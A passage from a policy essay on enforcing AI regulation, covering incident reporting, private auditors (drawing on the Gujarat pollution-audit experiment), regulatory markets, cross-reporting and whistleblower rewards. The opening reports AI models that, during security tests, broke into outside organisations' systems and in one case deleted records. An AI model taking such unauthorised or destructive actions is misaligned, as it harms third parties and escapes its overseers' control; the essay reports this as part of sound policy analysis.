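### Which incidents, and how fast

Many of these break-ins might not have counted as reportable incidents under Illinois's narrow definition. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes the case, in an automated entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), because the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A legal duty to report unauthorised access would have covered all the cases in the table, and officials could apply it without first judging how catastrophic an event might have been.

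Short deadlines get warnings out quickly, but the first account may be wrong. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, just within a 72-hour limit counted from discovery. Its account, published three days later, described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now believed the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real and had acted recklessly. It also reported that one model had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out. A regulator could require a brief notice within days and a full account after a longer investigation, and not penalise honest corrections.

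A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not apply to incidents it never discovers. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact. Its first search also missed the fourth break-in, which dated from January, because the company had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. A company that searched less thoroughly would have had less to report and could have appeared safer.

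Pfaff and Sanchirico's reasoning suggests that the penalty should be larger when someone else finds an incident in records that the developer kept but never searched. The law would also have to require developers to keep those records, because otherwise they could avoid the larger penalty by deleting them. An outside reviewer could check how much of the records a developer had searched and rerun part of the search, which is easier than judging whether the developer had looked hard from a low number of reports.

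Companies should face low penalties for incidents they find and report themselves, because other developers can learn from those incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and by the end of the month Irregular had notified every developer affected by the same fault. If the threat of a heavy fine had deterred OpenAI from disclosing, the other companies might have continued running the same tests with the internet connected.

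## Private auditors and how they are paid

Irregular told Meta and Google what their models had done, but the public learned of it from journalists. Both developers were Irregular's customers, so it had a commercial reason to leave disclosure to them. Any private auditor that works for the firm it checks may have the staff and skills that a regulator lacks, but it could also lose income by disclosing what the firm wants kept private.

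Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited firm hired its auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. They cited two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. In 2002 three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

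An auditor that cares only about money files a false report if

S + V > q × L,

where S is the cost it saves by skipping the work, V is the future business that a favourable report brings, q is the chance that someone exposes the report, and L is what the auditor then loses. Suppose skipping the measurements at a factory saves $500 and pleasing the owner brings $1,000 of future business. An exposed auditor would lose a licence worth $5,000, but the chance of exposure is only 2%. A false report then gains the auditor $1,500 and costs it $100 on average.

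If the regulator rechecks a fifth of all reports, the auditor's expected cost of filing a false report rises to $1,000, which is still less than the $1,500 gain. If the regulator instead picks the auditor itself, the gain falls to $500, which is still more than the original expected cost of $100. If it does both, the expected cost exceeds the gain by $500, so the factory could get a false report only by paying a bribe of more than that.

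### The experiment in Gujarat

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced private environmental audits in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants, and those with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to both the plant and the Board.

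The Board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. An auditor could not keep the same client for more than three consecutive years, and a plant that filed no report risked closure. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The Board thought the reports were useless and barely read them, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the Board ignored the reports.

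In 2009 and 2010 Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, a city that later hosted a market in pollution permits. They placed 233 plants in the new system at random and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four features:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
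3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the backchecks were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Auditors were therefore making up numbers that would not attract attention, rather than recording plants that kept their emissions just within the law. Across all pollutants,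 they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

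### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the gap to 0.11 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

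The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, which fits how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Similarly, an accurate audit would give an AI developer a reason to change only if a bad result led to a penalty or lost business.

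Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. This estimate depends mostly on assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### One package, with some public checking left in

The researchers tested the four features together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Some would probably have failed alone, since an auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

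There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, but the researchers did not introduce this pay at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent backcheck of one of their clients there, which suggests they responded to the risk of exposure.

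Under the new system, someone still had to pay honest, competent backcheckers to repeat a fifth of the readings independently. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over time if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. Research money also funded the central pool, so a permanent scheme would need its own source of funds.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the Board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The new rules included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes these as part of what the researchers had tested. Accuracy pay, the feature with the clearest separate evidence, is missing from both accounts of the reform.

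### More inspections by the same regulator

The Board could instead have sent more of its own inspectors. The same four economists tested this at the same time but published the results later, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at a random set of plants and had the Board assign the extra visits at random. The treated plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the limits, according to an earlier version of the paper, but their compliance rose only slightly.

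The reason seems to be that the Board already knew something about where to look. When it chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Random inspections found fewer of the extreme violators that the Board was willing to punish. Using a model fitted to the data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the Board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. In the 2014 version of the paper, they also estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost plants about half as much as one in the control group.

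These results complicate Becker's inequality, because doubling the number of visits does not double the expected fine if the extra visits go to plants the regulator would never fine. The Board's information about pollution was still poor, and the model predicts that better monitoring would lower emissions. Honest audits could therefore make inspections more useful by showing the Board which plants to visit.

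### Three designs for AI audits

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a new industry of private regulators for AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that letting companies write the rules puts decisions about public values in private hands.

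Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators, but may choose which and switch later. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, and expect the licence to stop them from competing on leniency.

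In one example, the government would require frontier developers to hire a licensed red-teaming company to test whether the developers' models could help someone make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide which testing companies were good enough and would keep re-evaluating their methods.

Ball (2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when its customers misused its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models. As in Fryer's two-track scheme, developers accept scrutiny in return for a benefit.

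A bill in Ohio offers a smaller reward. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, explains that a developer that submits to checks by a licensed verifier would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win by proving otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to charge verified developers less, and say that the verifiers should design and run the tests themselves.

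Illinois has already made yearly audits compulsory for large frontier developers from January 2028.

| | Gujarat experiment | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed regulators | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | Probably the developer | The developer |
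| Who checks the auditor? | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | The government, which tests whether it achieves the required results | The commission, through periodic audits | The state, which sees a redacted report |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | The Board, by striking it off | The developer by switching, or the government by revoking its licence | The developer by switching, or the commission by revoking its licence | The developer, as its client |

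All three AI designs let the developer choose the auditor, which is the first feature the Gujarat experiment removed, so V stays large in the inequality above. Hadfield and Clark, like Ball, rely on raising q and L instead of lowering V. L is high because a private regulator that loses its licence loses its whole business, but this deters poor work only if the government has a good chance of noticing it.

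That chance depends on the type of risk. A government can compare how many car accidents the clients of different private regulators have. Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison, so the government would have to check the tests themselves, as the engineering colleges did when they repeated the auditors' readings.

Illinois's design is the closest to the old Gujarat system, since the client picks the auditor and the state receives only what the client leaves in the report. Illinois could adopt parts of the new system without building a large agency. It could choose auditors at random from a list of qualified firms and pay them from the charge it already levies on large developers to administer the law. It could also pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

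### Paying a private regulator to stay alert

Governments might also pay private regulators directly, and the terms of payment matter. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators that can either invest in good testing tools or save the money. In the model, AI companies see their regulator's choice before deciding whether to take precautions.

One option is to pay the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, so that the government pays only for results. This fails if companies behave well whenever their regulator is competent, because a competent regulator then never catches anyone and never gets paid. It stops investing, and the companies go back to operating unsafely.

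Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator except those that have missed an unsafe company. Suppose good tools cost one unit of profit and the government pays 1.2 units. Companies are careful only under a regulator with good tools, and a regulator without them detects nothing.

| Regulator's profit | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
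|---|---|---|
| With good tools | −1 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Without them | 0 | 0 |

The payment has to be larger if a lazy regulator sometimes catches unsafe companies by luck. In the model it must exceed k/(1 − p²), where k is the extra cost of good tools and p is the lazy regulator's detection rate. The p is squared because the regulator oversees two competing companies and, when both are unsafe, keeps its payment only if it catches both. If p rises from zero to 50%, the minimum payment rises from k to about 1.33k.

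Bova and colleagues then simulated a market in which regulators and companies copy their more successful peers. With bounties, the companies behaved as if there were no private regulators. With vigilant incentives, many regulators bought good tools and companies became safer, though some regulators grew complacent once the companies were reliably safe. Regulators also stopped buying good tools if companies were unsafe regardless. With a 60% detection rate, a regulator would catch both companies only 36% of the time, so it would expect to earn 0.43 units on an investment of 1. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which adds users to a similar kind of model, also finds that the regulators' own incentives matter.

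The government can withhold the payment only if it discovers what the regulator missed, so the vigilant incentive needs a second source of information, just as accuracy pay in Gujarat needed backchecks. Unlike a bounty, both schemes pay auditors for work at firms that follow the rules, so auditors don't have to invent violations to get paid.

In the simulations, a government regulator with the same detection rate reduced risk more than private regulators did. It also slowed companies down when the risk was too small to justify it, whereas private regulators tended to stop investing in those cases. On balance, Bova and colleagues prefer the private market. But they assume that the government regulator never adjusts its effort, and a real one could. They also find that unnecessary regulation matters less when AI could do great harm to outsiders, which weakens the case against a government regulator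 for the most dangerous models.

### Leniency, few clients and few auditors

Critics of private regulation fear that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. Ball answers that revoking an auditor's licence would end the legal protection of all its clients, including those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a developer could save $5 million a year by choosing a lax auditor, and losing the protection would cost it $100 million. It would avoid the lax auditor if it thought the chance of revocation was more than 5% a year.

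This threat may not be credible in such a small industry. If three bodies certified all the frontier developers, revoking one licence could expose a third of the industry to lawsuits, so a commission might hesitate. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and intends it for serious misconduct. A body that was only somewhat lenient might therefore keep its licence and attract more clients.

Hadfield and Clark instead argue that private regulators would watch their competitors and could expose cheating, and that the government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators rather than a thousand companies. Supervising the regulators would be less work in an industry with many firms, but not in frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than auditors.

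The shortage of clients also threatens competition among auditors. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support several private regulators. They suggest limiting market share, making it easier to switch regulators, and licensing regulators in many countries so that they can find clients abroad. None of these measures would create more frontier developers. If ten developers shared three auditors, each auditor would have three or four clients, and losing one could cost it a quarter or more of its income. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, and each audit team could take on up to 15 plants.

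With so few clients, it is even more important that developers do not choose their own auditors. Random assignment works as well with ten firms as with 473, although it gives up the price competition that Hadfield and Clark want. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing. They accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but point out that this did not keep reporting reliable in the United States.

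Few people are qualified to audit a frontier model, and many of them work for the developers. Hadfield and Clark expect that a legal duty to buy audits would attract investment, so that groups such as METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, could grow and engineers could leave AI companies to found competing evaluators. The Gujarat experiment gives this some support, because more auditors volunteered for the better-paid system than it could use. But Ball notes that former employees may still own shares in the companies they would be checking. He suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry staff off the boards of private bodies and limiting their proportion of the workforce. Strict limits would make the shortage worse at first.

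Governments would need experts too. Hadfield and Clark say private regulation cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to supervise it. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing.

A small public team could still repeat some of an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model. It could also test the auditor directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could similarly have one safeguard weakened in the auditor's copy of the model. If the auditor then reported that every safeguard worked, the regulator would know that the auditor had not done its job. The test would work only if the developer did not warn the auditor.

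## Reports from employees, customers and rival firms

A firm's employees, customers and suppliers may already know what an auditor would have to discover. A regulator can ask them, but they need a reason to answer and to tell the truth. If two of them know the same fact, the regulator can question them separately and compare their answers, which is called cross-reporting.

### Two firms and one filter

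Suppose two factories share a chimney, and each pays half of the $1 million a year it costs to run its filter. Both know whether the filter ran. The regulator asks each of them in private. If both say it ran, neither pays a fine. If both say it was off, each pays a $2 million fine. If their answers differ, the regulator pays for an inspection that establishes whether it ran, fines the liar $10 million and gives the honest firm $1 million.

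If the filter was off, the firms' payoffs in millions of dollars are as follows, with firm A's first:

| | B admits it | B denies it |
|---|---|---|
| A admits it | −2, −2 | 1, −10 |
| A denies it | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Firm A does better by admitting the violation whatever B says. If B admits it, A loses $2 million instead of $10 million, and if B denies it, A gains $1 million instead of nothing. The same is true for B, so both admit it. Since the $2 million fine is larger than the $500,000 each firm saves by switching off the filter, they leave it on. The regulator never has to inspect, as long as the firms believe it would.

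Both firms would be better off if both denied the violation, so they may agree to lie. Either could gain $1 million by breaking the agreement, but the agreement will hold if the firm that broke it would lose more than that, for example because one firm supplies the other under a contract worth $3 million. The regulator can offer a larger reward, but the reward has to stay below the $10 million fine. With a $12 million reward, the firms could switch off the filter, have one admit it and the other deny it, and share a $2 million profit.

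Firms can also end up lying without any agreement. Suppose the regulator has no money for rewards and charges even a firm that confesses $1 million for its part in the violation. A firm that expects the other to lie now pays $1 million if it confesses and nothing if it lies, so it lies. If it expects the other to confess, it still confesses. The game has two equilibria, and the firms prefer the one in which both lie.

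The scheme also requires the inspection. Without it, the payments could depend only on the two answers, so the firms would have the same incentives whether or not the filter had run.

Cross-reporting works less well when both parties want the same thing reported to the regulator, as employers and employees often do. Naritomi, in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, cites Yaniv's argument that both can gain by hiding wages from the tax authority and sharing the savings.

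### Receipts as cross-reports

A value added tax (VAT) gives the buyer and seller opposite interests in reporting a sale. Suppose a miller in Chile, where the rate is 19%, sells flour to a baker for $100 and the baker sells the bread for $250. The miller owes $19 on the flour. The baker owes $47.50 on the bread but can deduct the $19 with a receipt from the miller. If the miller leaves the sale out of its books, an auditor who sees the baker's receipt will notice. If they both leave it out, the miller saves $19 but the baker pays $19 more, so they have no gain to share.

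People who buy the bread cannot deduct anything, so they have no reason to ask for a receipt, and the baker can hide the sale without their help. The problem can then spread up the supply chain. A baker who hides sales may want to hide purchases too, because books that show large flour purchases and few bread sales look suspicious. The miller will gladly sell the flour without a receipt.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) worked with Chile's tax authority to test the effect of receipts. Most Chilean firms did not send in their receipts, so the authority could compare the buyer's and seller's records of a sale only during an audit. In the first experiment, it sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them. Over the next four months, the letters raised the median firm's VAT payment by 7.6% compared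 with firms that got no letter. Letters that appealed to civic duty or described the authority's website had no clear effect on the median.

The firms mostly corrected their reported sales to consumers. Among firms that sold to both consumers and businesses, the letters raised the share reporting higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to businesses, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An auditor can catch a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has a receipt, so firms that had been hiding both kinds equally should have corrected their business sales more. Pomeranz concludes that receipts had already discouraged firms from hiding sales to businesses. This conclusion assumes that no other difference between the two kinds of sale affected the response.

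The second experiment traced how warning one firm of an audit affected its trading partners. The authority chose 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them about a coming audit. During the audits, officials recorded whom the firms had traded with before the warning. The warnings raised the share of suppliers declaring more VAT than a year earlier by about 4.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on the firms' business customers. This fits the theory, because a firm that starts to insist on receipts exposes its suppliers but gives its customers more to deduct. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only 27% of the firms, about the same share in each half.

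The suspected firms could already have asked for receipts, but the warning seems to have prompted them to do so. Pomeranz therefore calls the term "self-enforcement" misleading when applied to VAT. Receipts make each audit more effective, but they would not deter a firm that expected no audits.

### Paying customers to ask for receipts

In October 2007 the Brazilian state of São Paulo began rewarding shoppers for asking for receipts. Shoppers who gave the cashier their taxpayer number shared 30% of the VAT the shop paid, which came to about 1% of the purchase price. They also got a ticket in a monthly lottery for every $50 they spent. They could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and file a complaint if it had not.

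Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms, so the scheme affected them less. She estimates that the scheme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. Retailers also claimed more expenses, but the state's tax revenue still rose by 9.3% after paying for the rewards. The state did not choose the affected firms at random, so these estimates assume that retail and wholesale revenue would have moved together without the scheme, as they had before 2007.

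The state also had to pay rewards on sales that shops would have reported anyway. If every shopper had claimed the 30% reward, tax payments would have had to rise by 43% (0.3/0.7) for the state to break even. They rose by about 26%, but the scheme still made money because many shoppers never claimed it.

A shop that offered customers a discount to go without a receipt would have to match the reward, and each offer would reveal to another customer that the shop was evading tax. If each customer has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the shop, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 10 customers and 63% with 1,000. Naritomi found that the scheme had more effect in sectors with many customers and small purchases. Shops also reported 3% more revenue after the first complaint against them.

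The lottery may have made the discount harder to match. For at least six months, people who won as little as $5 asked for more receipts than people who had the same odds and lost. If shoppers value a lottery ticket at more than it is worth on average, a shop has to offer them more than the state spends on the ticket to match it.

An AI regulator could look for transactions in which the two sides have similarly opposed interests. A developer that wants to keep a model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a reason to understate its computing use, but a cloud company that rented out the chips has to bill for all of that use to get paid for it. The regulator could compare the developer's report with the bill. This would not work if the developer owned its data centres, and it would work less well if the cloud company had invested in the developer and also wanted it to stay below the threshold.

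### Passengers who object

Customers can also put pressure on a firm directly. In Kenya, many people travel in private minibuses called matatus, whose drivers can earn more by racing each other to the next passenger. *State versus Consumer Regulation* found that strict government rules for these vehicles had no statistically significant effect on accidents, despite strong political support.

Passengers could tell a reckless driver to slow down, but each would prefer that someone else did it. Suppose a minibus has two passengers, and each would lose 4 points from the embarrassment of speaking up. If one speaks up, the driver slows down a little, which is worth 2 points to each passenger. If both do, the driver slows down a lot, which is worth 8 points to each. A passenger who speaks up alone ends up 2 points worse off, so both may stay silent even though each would gain 4 points if they both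 spoke up. If the embarrassment took away only 1 point, each would speak up whatever the other did.

Habyarimana and Jack (2009) use a model of this kind in *Heckle and Chide*. They tried to make passengers less embarrassed to protest by putting up stickers that urged them to do so. The stickers went in a random half of 2,276 minibuses, and drivers who kept them up could win about a week's wages in a lottery. Insurance claims fell by a half to two-thirds, from a rate of about 10% a year. Drivers with stickers also reported more complaints from passengers.

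The effect was smaller in a second trial with 11,737 vehicles. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya*, stickers cut claims by 25% on average. Stickers with pictures of crashes cut them by 40%, while text-only stickers had little effect. The researchers found no significant change in passengers' behavior, and average speed fell by only 1 km/h, so it is unclear how the stickers prevented accidents.

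*Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that the vehicles with stickers had more accidents than the others before the second trial began, so some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal. After six months, only about 20% of the lottery winners that inspectors checked still had all their stickers. When the campaign expanded across Kenya, GiveWell estimated that between 20% and 50% of the targeted vehicles displayed stickers. It also heard that some drivers might be keeping their stickers in an envelope until they won the lottery.

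The Zusha! campaign delivered new stickers to 34,179 vehicles in early 2022. The charity recommender The Life You Can Save dropped the campaign that year because it had too little evidence about how well it would work in future, according to *Our Decision to No Longer Feature Zusha! On Our Best Charities List*. Another trial paid Kenyan minibus drivers to drive safely. Speeding fell by 29%, but *Safer Driving for a Price* reports that the improvement faded quickly.

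The first road safety stickers on Zambia's buses asked passengers to phone the road safety agency, which would call the bus's owner, who would call the driver. In *Impact of passenger engagement through road safety bus stickers*, Phiri, Prescott and colleagues (2018) point out that passengers remained in danger while these calls were made. The agency therefore designed new stickers that told passengers to speak out.

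It makes sense for passengers to speak directly to the driver because they can see the danger as it happens. Users of an AI model can likewise object to a bad answer, but they usually cannot see whether the developer skipped a safety test, while the developer's employees often can.

### An employee's choice

A firm with more employees has more people who might report it. Pomeranz cites a theory by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez that large firms evade less tax for this reason. As the theory predicts, small firms responded more to the letters in Chile, but much of the difference may be because they sell more to consumers.

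An employee who cares only about money will report a violation if

s × R > h × L,

where s is the chance that the report leads to a penalty, R is the reward, h is the chance of retaliation and L is what the employee would lose from it. Suppose the reward is $500,000 and the report has a 20% chance of success, so it is worth $100,000 on average. If the employee has a 60% chance of losing a job worth $300,000, the expected loss is $180,000, and the employee stays silent.

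The regulator could change this by raising the reward to more than $900,000, though even a large reward does little if the regulator leaves most tips unread. It could also protect employees well enough to halve the chance of retaliation, or investigate tips well enough to double their chance of success.

### Why a regulator should not act on every report

A firm may not know who reported it, but it can still threaten to punish the most likely suspect if inspectors arrive. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel showed that this threat is most effective against a regulator that acts on every report and never inspects without one, because every inspection then proves that somebody reported the firm. If the threat keeps everyone silent, the firm never has to bear the expense of carrying it out.

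They conclude that the regulator should make its response less predictable. Suppose only one employee knows about a violation, and the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that this employee has reported it. If the regulator inspects only after a report, an inspection makes the manager certain. If it inspects half of the firms with a report and 10% of those without one, the manager's suspicion after an inspection is

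(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

A manager who carried out the threat would punish a loyal employee 44% of the time, and would have to do so even if nobody reported anything.

The suspicion depends on the ratio between the two inspection rates, so doubling them to 100% and 20% would leave it at 56%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making an inspection a stronger sign that someone complained. But random inspections cost money, and a regulator that ignores half of all reports leaves some violations in place. It should probably make an exception when a report describes an immediate danger.

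### Rewards in practice

Two financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, run the best-known reward programmes in the United States. They pay informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC's programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. This figure does not show how many of the cases the SEC would have found anyway, or whether firms now break the law less often.

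In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 informants. Many of those payments were probably for older tips, but an informant's chance of a reward is evidently small. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the programme has only 30 to 50 staff, which works out at about 500 to 830 tips a year per staff member.

Research suggests that money encourages people to report wrongdoing but is seldom their only motive. Dyck and colleagues, cited by Naritomi, found that rewards and access to information both encouraged people to report corporate fraud in the United States. A review of experiments cited by Beri and Baker also found that rewards increase reporting, although the evidence conflicts on whether they weaken people's moral motives. Another study used interviews with 26 people who had reported drug companies under a law entitling them to a share of what the government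 recovered. Their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and half of them had stress-related health problems.

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% had a moral motive. Money was a motive for eight of the 30 (27%), but only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Ten had a grudge. Half complained inside the organisation first, though at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it.

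Between 57% and 67% of these 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases in which the facts were unclear, and four received death threats. All 30 drew attention to the wrongdoing and most became famous, so they may not be typical. The sample leaves out people whose reports drew no attention and people who decided not to report. Only four sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on a list of notable ones.

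### Rewards and protection at AI companies

Some AI laws already protect informants. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who came across a problem while doing other work might not be protected. Large developers must also give the covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect employees and contractors across the industry. None of these measures offers informants a reward.

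Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office that would pay AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty. They suggest more than the usual 10% to 30% unless penalties are very large, because insiders may be giving up lucrative careers in a close-knit industry. The office would also need enough staff to process tips, secure computer systems and a way to report anonymously, either online or through a lawyer. Beri and Baker would also ban retaliation, offer witness protection to people threatened with violence, and have advisers help employees work out whether they have seen a violation. This advice could matter a great deal under laws that require developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, since employees may find it hard to tell whether the company has broken a vague promise.

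The size of the fines limits the rewards such an office could pay. Suppose an engineer who reports a violation has a 60% chance of losing $2 million in future pay, and the report has a 20% chance of leading to a fine. A reward paid only if there is a fine would have to be at least $6 million to cover the engineer's expected loss. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so even all of it would be far too little. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, and about 1% of that would be enough. Under the American state laws, regulators therefore have to rely mainly on protecting employees from retaliation and on employees' consciences.

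The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more ambitious system called fine-insured bounties. The law would set a fine for each violation, and part of it would go to whoever proved the violation. Every firm would have to carry insurance that covered its fines, so the bounty would be paid even if the firm ran out of money. The insurer would also have a reason to watch the firm.

But insurance makes it harder to stop a firm from staging a violation to collect the bounty. Suppose the fine is $100 million, the bounty is $30 million and the firm pays only the first $10 million of the fine itself. The firm could break the rule, have an accomplice report it and share a $20 million profit at the insurer's expense. To prevent this, the firm's own share of the fine would have to be larger than the bounty, or the insurer would need the right to recover its money after a deliberate violation.

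A reward that grows with the fine may also tempt an employee to wait while a violation gets worse. The regulator could pay less to people who had known about the violation for a long time before reporting it.

### False reports and obvious sources

Larger rewards will attract more false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many lead to fines, since wrongful fines weaken deterrence, whether they result from false reports or inspectors' mistakes. The office therefore needs enough expertise to reject false reports, and should demand evidence before it imposes a fine.

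Rival developers may well hear about each other's violations, because they use some of the same contractors and hire each other's staff. But a developer would benefit from a delay to a competitor's launch whether or not its accusation was true, so reports from rivals need particular care. A regulator can treat a rival's report as a reason to look for evidence, and penalise rivals that knowingly make false claims.

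An honest source inside a developer may be easy to identify. If only four people know that the company skipped a test, all four come under suspicion when the regulator asks about it. Random checks can also make the source harder to identify. Suppose a developer has a list of 200 tests, and the regulator regularly asks for the records of 50 chosen at random, plus any test that an employee has reported. If managers had thought there was a 20% chance that someone on the team had reported the skipped test, a request for its records would raise that to 50%, or about 12.5% for each of the four. If the regulator asked only about reported tests, managers would know from the request that one of the four had reported it, and the chance for each would be 25%.

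There are so few frontier developers that a regulator would have the resources to make such requests, which would be useful spot checks even when nobody had reported anything. Employees also would not have to copy documents, which a company might discover from its computer logs, because they could tell the regulator which records to ask for.

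## Public disclosure and ratings

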